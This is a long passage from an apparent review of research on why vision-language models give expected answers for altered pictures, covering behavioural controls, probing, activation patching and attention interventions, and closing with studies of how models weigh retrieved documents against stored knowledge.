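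This problem is worst in the animal pictures from Vo and colleagues, where every edit adds exactly one leg. The usual number of legs made up 94.14% of the wrong answers, but this is weaker evidence of a prior than it looks, because a model that never noticed the extra leg would also give the usual number.

Larger edits are more informative. If an animal is shown with four legs instead of two, miscounting by one would give "three" or "five", and "two" would require a bigger mistake. When Alzahrani and colleagues grouped their pictures by the size of the edit, the usual number still accounted for at least 22% of answers where parts had been added. Pictures with parts removed are better evidence still, since a model cannot reach the usual number by overlooking a leg. It would have to mistake something else for a leg or rely on the usual number.

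A nameless object, like the four-pointed star drawn by code, would show how often the model simply miscounts, but *CounterCount* has no matched control of this kind. For the five-legged dog, the control could be an invented machine with five prongs similar to the legs in size, spacing and overlap. If a model says "four" for 10% of the five-pronged machines and 70% of the five-legged dogs, miscounting explains about 10 of the 70 percentage points and the prior probably explains the other 60.

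Wang and colleagues' plain drawings come closest to separating a failure to see from a failure to use. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right direction for 78.2% of simple marked objects but only 45.9% of the altered pictures. For the position of one object relative to another, it scored 80.8% on coloured shapes and 41.2% on altered pictures. The model could evidently do both tasks and use the answer options, though some of the gap may still come from difficulty seeing the altered pictures.

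The control objects also must not create their own expectations. In the grids from Vo and colleagues, 56% of the wrong counts matched the count expected from the surrounding cells. A machine with pairs of prongs and one odd prong could create a similar expectation.

### Asking about the evidence first

Another approach is to ask separate questions about what the picture contains, then see whether the final answer agrees with them. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, did this with photographs and captions that had a word missing. In one photograph, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a model that relies on the text is likely to write "volleyball". The test has four stages:

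1. Ask whether the image shows anyone playing soccer.
2. Ask whether the women are playing soccer and whether the men are playing volleyball.
3. Ask whether the women are playing volleyball and whether the men are playing soccer.
4. Ask the model to complete the caption.

The table covers cases where the model chose a wrong word from the caption alone. In each cell, the first figure is for cases where it kept that word after receiving the photograph, and the second is for cases where it corrected the word.

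| Model | Stage 1 correct | Stage 2 correct | Stage 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% / 98.7% | 87.5% / 94.4% | 16.1% / 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% / 78.2% | 74.4% / 89.4% | 25.6% / 57.6% |
| OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4% / 93.9% | 88.6% / 95.8% | 25.0% / 52.7% |
| OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8% / 95.4% | 83.8% / 97.5% | 29.7% / 61.1% |

High scores in the first two stages are weak evidence that the models that kept the wrong word saw who was playing what. The right answer is always "yes" in those stages and always "no" in the third, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%, 100% and 0%. Gemma's scores were close to that, at 92.9%, 87.5% and 16.1%. A model should get credit for seeing the relationship only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one.

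Fang and colleagues found that when the models answered all the perception questions correctly, they also completed the caption correctly in 90 to 98% of cases. Failing to use evidence they had seen was therefore fairly uncommon on these photographs. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the model, given only the text, had favored a wrong word over the right one by at least 99 to 1. Some groups had only about 50 cases, so the individual gaps are unreliable, but all five models showed a drop. The photographs were ordinary and the largest model had 12 billion parameters, so neither figure transfers directly to pictures of five-legged dogs.

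If a model passes the perception questions but fails the last one, that suggests prior dominance. Failing the perception questions is harder to interpret, because the prior can affect those answers too. A model whose prior associates women on a beach with volleyball may answer "yes" when asked whether they are playing it, even if it perceived the ball clearly.

Letting the model describe the picture in its own words avoids the yes-or-no problem. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars of different colours. A good response lists the colours or asks which car the user means. On 457 such questions, five models gave a single answer between 95.8% and 100% of the time.

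The researchers then told the models to list the possible cars before answering. Good responses rose to between 15% and 89%, depending on the model, but many responses listed several cars and then settled on one anyway. Marking the objects in the photograph did little for four of the five models, and good responses averaged 18.3% across all five. The average was 89.4% when the researchers kept the marks and also told the models to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide. The models still answered normally when only one object matched, so they were not just asking for clarification every time.

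This clearly shows that a model can put the evidence in writing and still not use it. The cause may differ from the one in conflict items, because nothing in the photographs contradicts stored knowledge, and a model may reasonably assume that the user means the most prominent car. The successful instructions included a choice between answering, listing and asking for clarification, so they may have worked by making clear what the tester wanted.

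The same idea applies to the five-legged dog. A tester can ask the model to list each leg and its position, then ask for the total. If the list has five entries and the total is "four", the model has contradicted its own description. Listing the legs may make the model examine the picture more carefully, so the tester should also ask for the total in a separate conversation. Even then, a correct list in one conversation does not prove that the model detected all five legs in the other.

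### Making the evidence easier to see

If a model misses a detail because it is small or hard to find, pointing it out or enlarging it should help. Size may well matter. The models that Vo and colleagues tested counted the altered parts of shoe logos correctly 17.57% of the time, but those of car logos, which take up little of the picture, only 0.44% of the time. But rescaling whole pictures to three different resolutions barely changed accuracy.

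Sun and colleagues tested this idea with PriVE-Tools, an extension of their benchmark that adds visual aids to the altered pictures. A *box* marks the relevant area, a *crop* enlarges it and removes much of the surroundings, and a *zoom panel* shows the enlargement beside the full picture. They prepared the aids in advance, so the model did not have to work out where to look, and included no words or arrows that would give away the answer. The table gives the change in percentage points from the altered picture alone, averaged over the five domains.

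| Model | Crop: accuracy | Crop: usual answers | Zoom panel: accuracy | Zoom panel: usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | −4.3 | +4.2 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.1 | −9.5 | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.5 | +3.4 | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.2 | +2.9 | −2.8 | +3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −2.4 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −5.7 | −2.8 | −8.3 | −1.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −7.2 | +9.2 | −5.2 | +6.6 |
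| Gemma-3-27B | −1.6 | +3.6 | −0.7 | +2.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, so some of its errors probably came from difficulty finding or resolving the detail. It did slightly better with the zoom panel, which keeps the full picture in view, than with the crop. Its gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on hiding the rest of a familiar object, which could weaken the prior. Even with the panel, Claude gave the usual answer about 40% of the time.

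The open models' accuracy mostly fell, which suggests that they handled the extra panels and tight crops badly. An aid that confuses a model can't show how the model would have done with a clearer view, so the open models may still have had trouble seeing. Boxes led to the same split, raising accuracy by 5.5 points for the two commercial models and lowering it by 6.1 for the open ones, although the open models' runs were incomplete in two domains.

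The effect also depended on the task. Crops raised average accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points. Zoom panels raised it by 5.3 points on brain scans, where the share of usual answers fell by 10.5 points and the share of other wrong answers rose by 5.2, so correct answers replaced only about half of the lost usual answers. On counting, boxes, crops and panels all lowered accuracy, by at least 3.1 points. Outlines around the parts to be counted raised it by 0.7 points for the commercial models and lowered it by 6.5 for the others. Finding the parts was apparently not the main obstacle to counting them, at least when the prompt had just stated the usual number.

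Results are also harder to interpret when the model itself decides whether to crop and zoom. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for this, its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, from 23.18% to 25.08%, but it used them on just 29.66% of the questions. The tools can't help if the model doesn't use them to check a familiar logo, so the small gain may reflect how rarely it used them rather than how well it could see when it did.

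### Weakening the prior

The opposite control keeps the evidence unchanged and weakens the prior's influence. If the model then answers correctly, the evidence was already readable.

Alzahrani and colleagues first changed the question, asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot". Accuracy and the share of usual answers hardly changed, so the name in the question was not what prompted the usual answer. They infer that the knowledge must come from the visual side, but the result doesn't establish this. A model could recognise a parrot in the picture and then recall a fact about parrots that it learned from text.

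They next made the subject harder to recognise by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Across 16 models, accuracy rose by 4.3 points and usual answers fell by 4.8. The blur could not hide the subject completely, because a sharp leg or feather still suggests a bird. It also marked the parts to be counted, much as a box would, because they were the only sharp areas in the picture. Putting boxes around the same parts without blurring anything would help show whether the changes came from obscuring the subject or from marking the parts.

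Warning about altered pictures and switching on reasoning each gave a gain of about 4 points. Either change may lead a model to examine the picture more closely as well as to rely less on its expectations. The picture stayed the same, so the corrected answers show that the necessary detail was available. Most of the errors remained, and their cause is still unknown.

Removing the background had a much larger effect in the study by Vo and colleagues. In the table, the share of other wrong answers follows from the first two rows, since the three kinds of answer must add up to 100%:

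| | Original altered pictures | Background removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.05% | 38.14% | +21.09 |
| Usual answer | 75.70% | 35.12% | −40.58 |
| Other wrong answer | 7.25% | 26.74% | +19.49 |

About half of the answers that moved away from the usual number became correct, and about half became a different mistake. The share that became correct was smaller for o4-mini, whose usual answers fell by 45.2 points while its accuracy rose by only 12.3. One would expect this if the models often could not count correctly and the prior had been hiding this second problem until they stopped giving the usual number.

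The background study tests more than the prior, because the researchers cropped the animals and logos, which can make the important parts larger. They used code to remove or substantially change the surroundings of flags, boards and other drawings. Some of the new correct answers may therefore come from a better view, and some of the new mistakes from an unfamiliar one.

The pattern was similar for longer reasoning. As models used more reasoning tokens, their accuracy rose to about 40% on the questions examined and then declined, while the share of usual answers kept falling. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking. But a model probably reasons longest about the pictures that are hardest for it, which would produce the same curve even if the extra reasoning did no harm. One reasoning model, o3, used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions, so it answered many of them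 quickly, as a model without reasoning would.

### Worked examples

Wang and colleagues used worked examples in the prompt to test what a model can already do. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they showed the model pictures of other animals along with the correct leg counts. If the examples correct the answer without retraining, the model could probably already count the legs but was not doing so.

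Examples can help simply by making the answer format clear or revealing that one answer is especially common. The researchers therefore balanced the answers in the examples as far as possible, included both ordinary and altered pictures, and repeated the test with ten sets of examples. If the models were only learning the format, the examples should help about equally on ordinary and altered pictures.

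With 16 examples, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones, averaged over counting, colour, shape, direction and position. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. When the researchers combined both kinds of picture, five models of roughly 30 billion parameters, from different families, improved by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

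In the counting task, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. The model must have been getting useful information from the pictures, because guessing cannot explain most of the gain. The loss might suggest that the examples had merely taught it to avoid the usual number. But the possible answers ran from one to five, so a model that switched to a different number at random would be right a quarter of the time and gain at most 25 points. Adding or subtracting one leg would be a better guess, but unless the model could tell altered animals from ordinary ones, it would lose far more than 7 points on the ordinary ones.

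The method works only where the underlying ability is sound. The gains were smaller for altered animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. On 450 drawings of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where prior knowledge of animals plays no part, examples helped with some numbers but made others worse, including 10 and 15. The examples seem to bring out an ability the model already has rather than create a new one.

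A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may be poor at learning from examples. The Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 11.5 points on altered pictures in the direction task. Shuffling the labels in the examples changed the small models' results little, so they were apparently making little use of the examples' content.

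Vo and colleagues earlier found that examples of altered animals did not help, and some reasoning models even generated objections to the examples' validity. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in the models they tested. For now, a correction after well-balanced examples is good evidence of prior dominance, but a failure to correct is only weak evidence for any explanation.

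### From results to diagnosis

The table collects the controls for a model that gives the usual answer to an altered picture. A "nameless object" has the same number of parts but no expected number.

| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model miscounts the nameless object just as often, and its errors there land on the same numbers | Perception failure | The nameless object may be harder to read than the familiar one |
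| It counts the nameless object correctly but gives the usual number for the familiar one | Prior dominance | The parts may overlap more in the familiar picture |
| It accepts true statements about the altered part and rejects false ones, then gives the usual answer | Prior dominance | The earlier questions may have made it look more closely than usual |
| It fails the perception questions too | Undecided | The prior may have affected those answers as well |
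| Enlarging the detail corrects the answer while the whole object stays in view | Perception failure, at least in part | A clearer view can also overcome a strong prior |
| A warning or balanced examples correct the answer, with no change to the picture | Prior dominance | The model may have started guessing unusual answers, which ordinary pictures would reveal |
| Weakening the prior replaces usual answers with other wrong ones | Mixed: the prior was hiding a perception failure | The change may have made the picture harder to read |
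| A clearer view and a weaker prior each correct some answers | Mixed: the model sees the detail faintly and fills in the rest from its prior | Different pictures may fail for different reasons |
| Nothing changes the answer | Undecided | The model may ignore the aids and examples, so the tester needs to examine its internal activations |

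## Looking inside the model for evidence it did not use

The controls described so far all rely on a model's answers, which may not show what the model perceived. With an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. If they can tell from those numbers whether a banana is blue or yellow, but the model still answers "yellow" for a blue one, poor perception becomes a less likely explanation.

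### Reading and changing a model's internal states

A VLM turns the question and the picture into *tokens*, often several hundred for the picture alone. The tokens pass through a stack of *layers*, usually a few dozen. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers. A layer updates these states in two steps. *Attention* moves information between tokens through separate units called *heads*, and then a small network called an *MLP* processes each token on its own. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's state into a score, or *logit*, for every word it could produce next. If "blue" scores one logit higher than "yellow", "blue" is about 2.7 times as likely.

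| Method | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict the colour from hidden states | Can the colour be read from these states? |
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own final scoring step to the state at an earlier layer | Which answer is ahead at this layer? |
| Activation patching | Copies hidden states from a run on one picture into a run on another | Does changing these states change the answer? |

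Patching is the only one of these methods that changes the computation, so it is the only one that tests for cause and effect.

### A blue banana, layer by layer

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used all three methods to study why a VLM might call a blue banana yellow. They call prior dominance "arbitration failure". They tested ten open-weight models on 493 recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact.

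They first used the logit lens to compare, at each layer, the score of the colour in the picture ("blue") with the score of the usual colour ("yellow"), using the best-scoring of six written forms of each word. The *crossover* is the first layer at which "blue" overtakes "yellow" and stays ahead at the next layer. The table shows six of the models. The distance ratio and the patching results are explained below.

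| Model | Crossover, as share of depth | "Blue" ahead at the final layer | Distance ratio | Answers flipped, all tokens patched | Answers flipped, image tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 1.00 | 68% | 67% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 42% | 91% | 1.20 | 78% | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71% | 75% | 1.02 | 82% | 57% |
| InternVL2 8B | 66% | 58% | 0.96 | 63% | 51% |
| InternVL2 26B | 37% | 87% | 0.99 | 72% | 72% |
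| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57% | 96% | 0.96 | 84% | 84% |

An early crossover did not guarantee success. LLaVA-OneVision and the smaller InternVL2 crossed over at similar depths, but "blue" finished ahead 96% of the time in one and 58% in the other.

These percentages count a picture as a success if "blue" outscores "yellow", even if some other word scores higher than both. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the colour in the picture ranked between 69th and 559th among all possible next words, so the next word was probably often neither colour. In a later experiment with 293 of the pictures, InternVL2's accuracy was 83.6%, far above 58%, so many of its recorded failures were probably not wrong answers.

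The researchers next measured how strongly the change of colour affected each model's hidden states. They calculated the distance between the hidden states for the blue banana and those for the yellow one, three-quarters of the way to the crossover. If a model answers "yellow" because the blue hardly affected its hidden states, the distance should be smaller when it fails. The distance ratio in the table is the average distance for successes divided by the average for failures. It ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. Only LLaVA-v1.5 7B had significantly larger distances for successes, and three models had significantly larger distances for failures.

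Such a distance is a coarse measure, because any difference between the two pictures adds to it, whether or not it helps the model name the colour. How closely the distance tracks correct answers can also depend on the layer. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, measured the distance between a model's states with and without the picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this distance correlated only weakly with correct answers (0.15) before about layer 18 to 20, but strongly (0.72) after that. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took their main measurements before that point, where a weak correlation with success may be normal.

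Their probes are better evidence. At 10% of the way through each network, a probe could detect the altered colour with an AUC above 0.86. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes were about equally confident on successes and failures, with differences below 0.03, which makes it unlikely that the colour was missing from the failed cases. However, the researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a more targeted test. These probes might, for example, have learned to detect only that a picture looks recoloured.

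The most quoted result compares the seven smaller models with one another. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.847 with the average gap between "blue" and "yellow" at the final layer, but only 0.198 with the distance between hidden states. Neither figure is strong evidence that success depends on the final decision rather than on perception. Success means that "blue" leads at the final layer, so a model with a larger average lead will almost inevitably succeed more often. The distances are not comparable across models because each model has its own internal scale, so the averages of 179 for DeepSeek-Janus and 3.8 for LLaVA-Next don't show which model perceived colour better. With only seven models, a correlation of 0.198 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.7 to 0.8.

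Comparing individual pictures avoids the problem of small numbers. Over 3,451 combinations of model and picture, the distance predicted success with an AUC of 0.528, barely better than chance. This result agrees with the distance ratios, though it also depends on the doubtful definition of success.

### What the patching and steering show

To test for cause and effect, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues saved a model's hidden states for the yellow banana and copied them into its run on the blue one, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. They did this for 100 pictures in each of nine models. Replacing the states of all the tokens flipped the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60 to 84% of cases, while replacing only the last token's state flipped it in 0 to 1%.

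The larger flip rates are less informative than they look because they mostly measure how often the model gives different answers to the two pictures. Later layers work only from the states they receive, so once every state comes from the yellow banana picture, the model computes its next word as if it had been shown that picture, whichever layer the researchers chose.

Replacing only the image tokens' states produced most of the flips, and in the three largest models it produced all of them. Replacing only the question tokens' states flipped at most 2%. At the chosen layer, the colour information that would decide the answer was therefore still mainly in the image tokens and had not yet reached the last token.

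All these flips started with a correct answer. Inserting states from the yellow banana cannot correct a model that already says "yellow", so the experiment shows what a correct answer depends on, but not why other answers were wrong. To explain a failure, a tester would have to change part of a failed run and get "blue".

The study's *steering* experiment comes closer to this. The researchers used 200 training pictures to calculate the average difference between hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures, then added that difference to every token's state. In another version, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, to strengthen features linked to altered pictures and weaken those linked to ordinary ones. They tried both versions on three models.

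Steering at the best of the five layers tried raised accuracy on the other 293 pictures by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. In InternVL2, the model with the largest gain, steering corrected 14 of about 48 initial errors and introduced 3 new ones. Most of the initial errors remained, so the experiment does not establish that a poor final decision caused them.

The errors that steering corrected may instead have occurred because the model registered the colour too weakly. For InternVL2, steering worked best at the third layer and gained at most 0.3 points near the crossover. Adding the average difference at an early layer strengthens the signal that the picture is unusual, which would help in that case too.

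The study covers little beyond colour. It includes 727 pictures with altered sizes, but the researchers treat those results with caution. When they reversed the question from "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", the results agreed in only 48 to 54% of cases, which suggests the models were responding to keywords rather than comparing sizes.

### Readable information that has no effect

A probe can succeed without detecting the property it was meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that mainly recognises particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two safeguards. In a *control task*, the tester trains the probe on random labels. If it learns them as well as the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the model. In a removal test, the tester deletes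 the part of the hidden state that the probe relies on and checks whether the model's performance changes.

A model may encode information that has no effect on its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes on a grid until it made no mistakes. The model gives its answer from a summary token. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from that token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the token's state there with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. The replacement changed the answer only when it was made in the final layers.

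The tokens for the shapes themselves showed the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, probes read the total count from them poorly, but when Huang and Chang copied the state of one shape in a two-shape picture into the same shape in a one-shape picture, the model's answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, probes could read the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. A tester who relied on probes alone would have been wrong at both stages about which tokens affected the answer.

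A probe might read information in a form that the rest of the model can't use. *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark on counting repeated actions in videos, addresses this by placing a linear probe at the final layer. The model's own scoring step is also linear and reads the same state, so the probe has no more capacity than the model does. After training on 1,000 labelled clips, the probe's counts were much more accurate than the model's answers.

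This makes it easier to believe that a model can fail to report information it has. But it also weakens the case that stored knowledge causes the failure, because the number of times someone repeats an action has no well-known answer. The model's answers clustered around a few numbers whatever the true count was, so a general tendency to give certain numbers could have the same effect as a prior. Finding the number five inside a model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog has is therefore not enough to prove prior dominance. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) makes a helpful comparison for ordinary counting by training one probe to predict the true count and another to predict the model's answer from the same states.

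A failed probe is also inconclusive. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that linear probes could stop detecting an object's usual colour in one part of a VLM and detect it again further along. The information must have been present in between, in a form that a linear probe could not read.

### When the picture overrides memory

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies the same conflict in cases where the model usually follows the picture. It pairs strange pictures with unfinished sentences, such as a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". From the sentence alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the most likely word at 26%. Across 436 such examples, the word from common knowledge was more likely than the word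 from the picture only 27% of the time.

A logit lens analysis showed that attention tended to favour the picture and the MLPs tended to favour common knowledge, especially in late layers. The next step was to pick the 20 heads that most favoured each side. The heads favouring the picture directed about 60% of their attention to image tokens, compared with an average of 22% for all heads.

Weakening the picture heads' attention to the image and strengthening the other heads' attention to the text raised how often the common-knowledge word won from 27% to 74%. The reverse change lowered it to 16%. Similar changes to 100 random heads had little effect. Weakening the picture heads did not change accuracy on a standard test of whether objects are present in a picture, so they do not seem necessary for vision in general.

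The 74% measures how often the common-knowledge word ranked above the word from the picture, not how often the model would have said "moon". At the strongest setting, other words often ranked above both, and the common-knowledge word's average rank among all possible next words fell from 3rd to 31st. The heads clearly influence which of the two words ranks higher, but the intervention also disrupts the model.

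Lietzow and colleagues looked for the attention heads that let a model answer from general knowledge when a picture contradicts it. They kept only the examples where the model answered two questions correctly. Shown a blue strawberry, for instance, it had to say that strawberries are usually "red" and that the one in the picture was "blue". This left 73 to 212 examples per model. They then set the output of a small group of heads (8 to 24 per model) to zero at the last token.

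This changed "red" to "blue" in 68 to 96% of cases. When the question was about the strawberry in the picture, the same operation changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a few specific heads to answer from memory. In one small model, a single head flipped 58.7% of the "red" answers, while in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the most important head flipped only 9.4%.

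They also repeated the experiment on strange scenes like those Ortu and colleagues used. Removing the heads changed 38 to 59% of the answers that came from memory and 4 to 14% of those that came from the picture. The samples were small (17 to 33 examples per model), and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

These heads could plausibly be the cause when a model wrongly calls a blue strawberry red, but the experiment did not include such errors. The heads may instead help the model follow the instruction in the word "usually", and Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the contrast they found between prompts. When they chose heads by changing the picture instead of the prompt, removing them flipped up to 40.6% of answers from the picture, so the size of the asymmetry depends on how the heads are chosen. A direct test would remove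 the original heads in runs where the model was asked about the strawberry in the picture and wrongly answered "red".

The studies agree that information from the picture gets well into the network, that attention plays a large part in carrying it to the answer, and that the picture's answer tends to appear before the one from memory. In LLaVA-NeXT, for example, patches carrying the picture's answer flipped half of the responses by layer 12 of 32, while patches carrying the answer from memory did so only by layer 31. The studies also agree more than their titles suggest about which source's answer usually finishes ahead. Even in the study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, "blue" finished ahead of "yellow" for most pictures in every model.

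Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last token, a standard method, fails in VLMs, but Lietzow and colleagues got it to work, even when the two runs differed only in the picture. The choice of layer probably explains the disagreement. When the picture changed, Lietzow and colleagues found most of the effect in the later part of the network, starting 52 to 76% of the way through. Patching the last token at a layer before the colour information has reached it will have no effect, so a failure there doesn't show that the method is faulty.

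### Whether the finding carries over to counting

VLMs handle altered pictures best when the altered attribute is colour, so an explanation of their colour errors may not apply to their counting errors. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested counting with pictures from VLMBias, such as an ostrich with three legs. They trained a small neural network, instead of a linear classifier, as a probe at every layer to predict a count from one to nine.

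They then looked at the pictures for which a model gave the usual count. In 49.8% of these failures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version, the probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half, before the usual count became more probable at later layers. In these cases, the model may well have registered the extra part and then answered from its prior. In the other cases, the probes found no such clear sign of the true count. The model may have failed to perceive the extra part, or the probes may have missed the true count.

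Even the positive cases are open to doubt. A case counts as positive if the probe is right at just one of many layers, so the probe has several chances to be right by luck. Every altered animal also has exactly one extra leg, so a probe that could recognise an ostrich and detect something odd about it could predict "three" without any count of the legs.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the edit affected the model's answer. On 197 pairs of pictures, the 3B model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. Copying the last token's state from the run on the altered picture into the run on the ordinary one had little effect before about layer 21 of 36. The effect grew most at layer 27, where the average shift towards the altered count rose from 0.07 to 0.22 logits, almost entirely because of that layer's attention step.

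After the final layer, the shift was 0.30 logits. A swap there replaces the model's scores with those for the altered picture, so 0.30 is the whole average effect of the edit. It multiplies the odds of the true count over the usual one by only about 1.35. The late layers do affect the answer, as in the colour studies, but the extra leg has very little effect on it. The experiment doesn't show whether the late layers suppressed a clear signal or received a faint one.

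The pictures in *CounterCount* come with outlines of the parts to be counted, so Alzahrani and colleagues could measure how much attention the last token gave to those parts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts received 35.2% more attention when the model counted correctly than when it did not, and in Gemma-3-4B they received 19.6% more. Low attention might cause the errors, but the parts may also be harder to find in some pictures, which would lower both attention and accuracy.

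To separate these explanations, the researchers directly increased attention to the marked parts. In selected heads, they multiplied the weight on those parts by two or three, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. If a part has 2% of a head's attention, tripling its weight raises its share to 0.06/1.04, or 5.8%. In some settings, they also blocked those heads' attention to the rest of the picture.

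Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open-weight models, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.0 points. Every model improved, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. The researchers call this an upper bound because they tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one, so some of the gain is probably luck.

Since the change added nothing to the picture, the corrected answers must have come from information already in the image tokens. Alzahrani and colleagues infer that models have the evidence and underuse it. That is reasonable for the corrected pictures, but the outlines also showed the model where to look, which would help equally if it had failed to find the parts. Accuracy on the altered pictures had averaged about 50% before the change, so the large majority of the errors remained. Neither the attention measurements nor the probes can yet show whether,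 for those errors, the model lost the count after perceiving it or never had it.

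## Results with retrieved documents

A model that receives one clear document usually follows it, even when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. In early studies, models often gave their stored answers instead. Much of the change comes from how researchers wrote the documents and what they asked the models to do with them.

### Why early models looked stubborn

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that question-answering models often gave the original answer after entity substitution. Two years later, Xie and colleagues tested newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on substituted passages and on passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch. The models still tended to keep their stored answers when given substituted passages, but they nearly always switched when given the written ones. When two of the written passages contradicted the model's memory and none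 supported it, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The same models were tested on both kinds of passage, so how the passages were written must account for much of the difference.

A document can have this effect without being persuasive. Jeripity Venkata gave five newer models a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The sentence contained no argument or source, but unlike many substituted passages, it had no trace of the old answer either. Such traces probably explain the early results better than a lack of convincing detail does.

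Those three models answered only 46 to 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, so the sentence often contradicted an answer that was already wrong. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time on questions about the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia views, where they were more likely to know the answer.

Added detail can still make a model more likely to follow a false document. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models they tested, by a median of 0.19. Length alone does not explain the increase, since unrelated filler had mixed effects.

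Xie and colleagues also gave models both passages that supported their stored answer and passages that contradicted it. The table shows memorisation ratios on PopQA, with each column labelled by the number of supporting passages, then the number of contradicting ones.

| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 0 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
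| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 83.7% | 91.7% |

One supporting passage was enough to return GPT-4 to its stored answer half the time, even when two other passages contradicted that answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It can be reasonable, because a reader with a reliable memory should use it to break a tie between two documents. But GPT-4's memory was unreliable here, as it had been wrong on nearly half of the original questions. In the one-against-one case, GPT-4 had also written the supporting passage itself, which may have made the passage easier to accept.

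A document can displace a stored answer even when it doesn't contain another answer to the question. ChatGPT and Llama 2 7B first answered a set of questions without a passage. When the only passage was then irrelevant to the question, ChatGPT gave its stored answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B gave an answer drawn from the irrelevant text in 92.4% of cases.

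### Small errors and large ones

The next studies looked at how wrong a document can be before a model rejects it. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark from Wu and colleagues, covers drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The researchers altered each answer to varying degrees. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They made a slight, a significant and a comical change to each name and place, so "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" and "Blob Lawnface".

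The further the document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. This is sensible, but a model can do it without remembering the right answer. Anyone who knows roughly how fast people run can reject a time of 90 seconds for the men's 100 metres. A dose 20% above the correct maximum is harder to catch, and following it could do harm.

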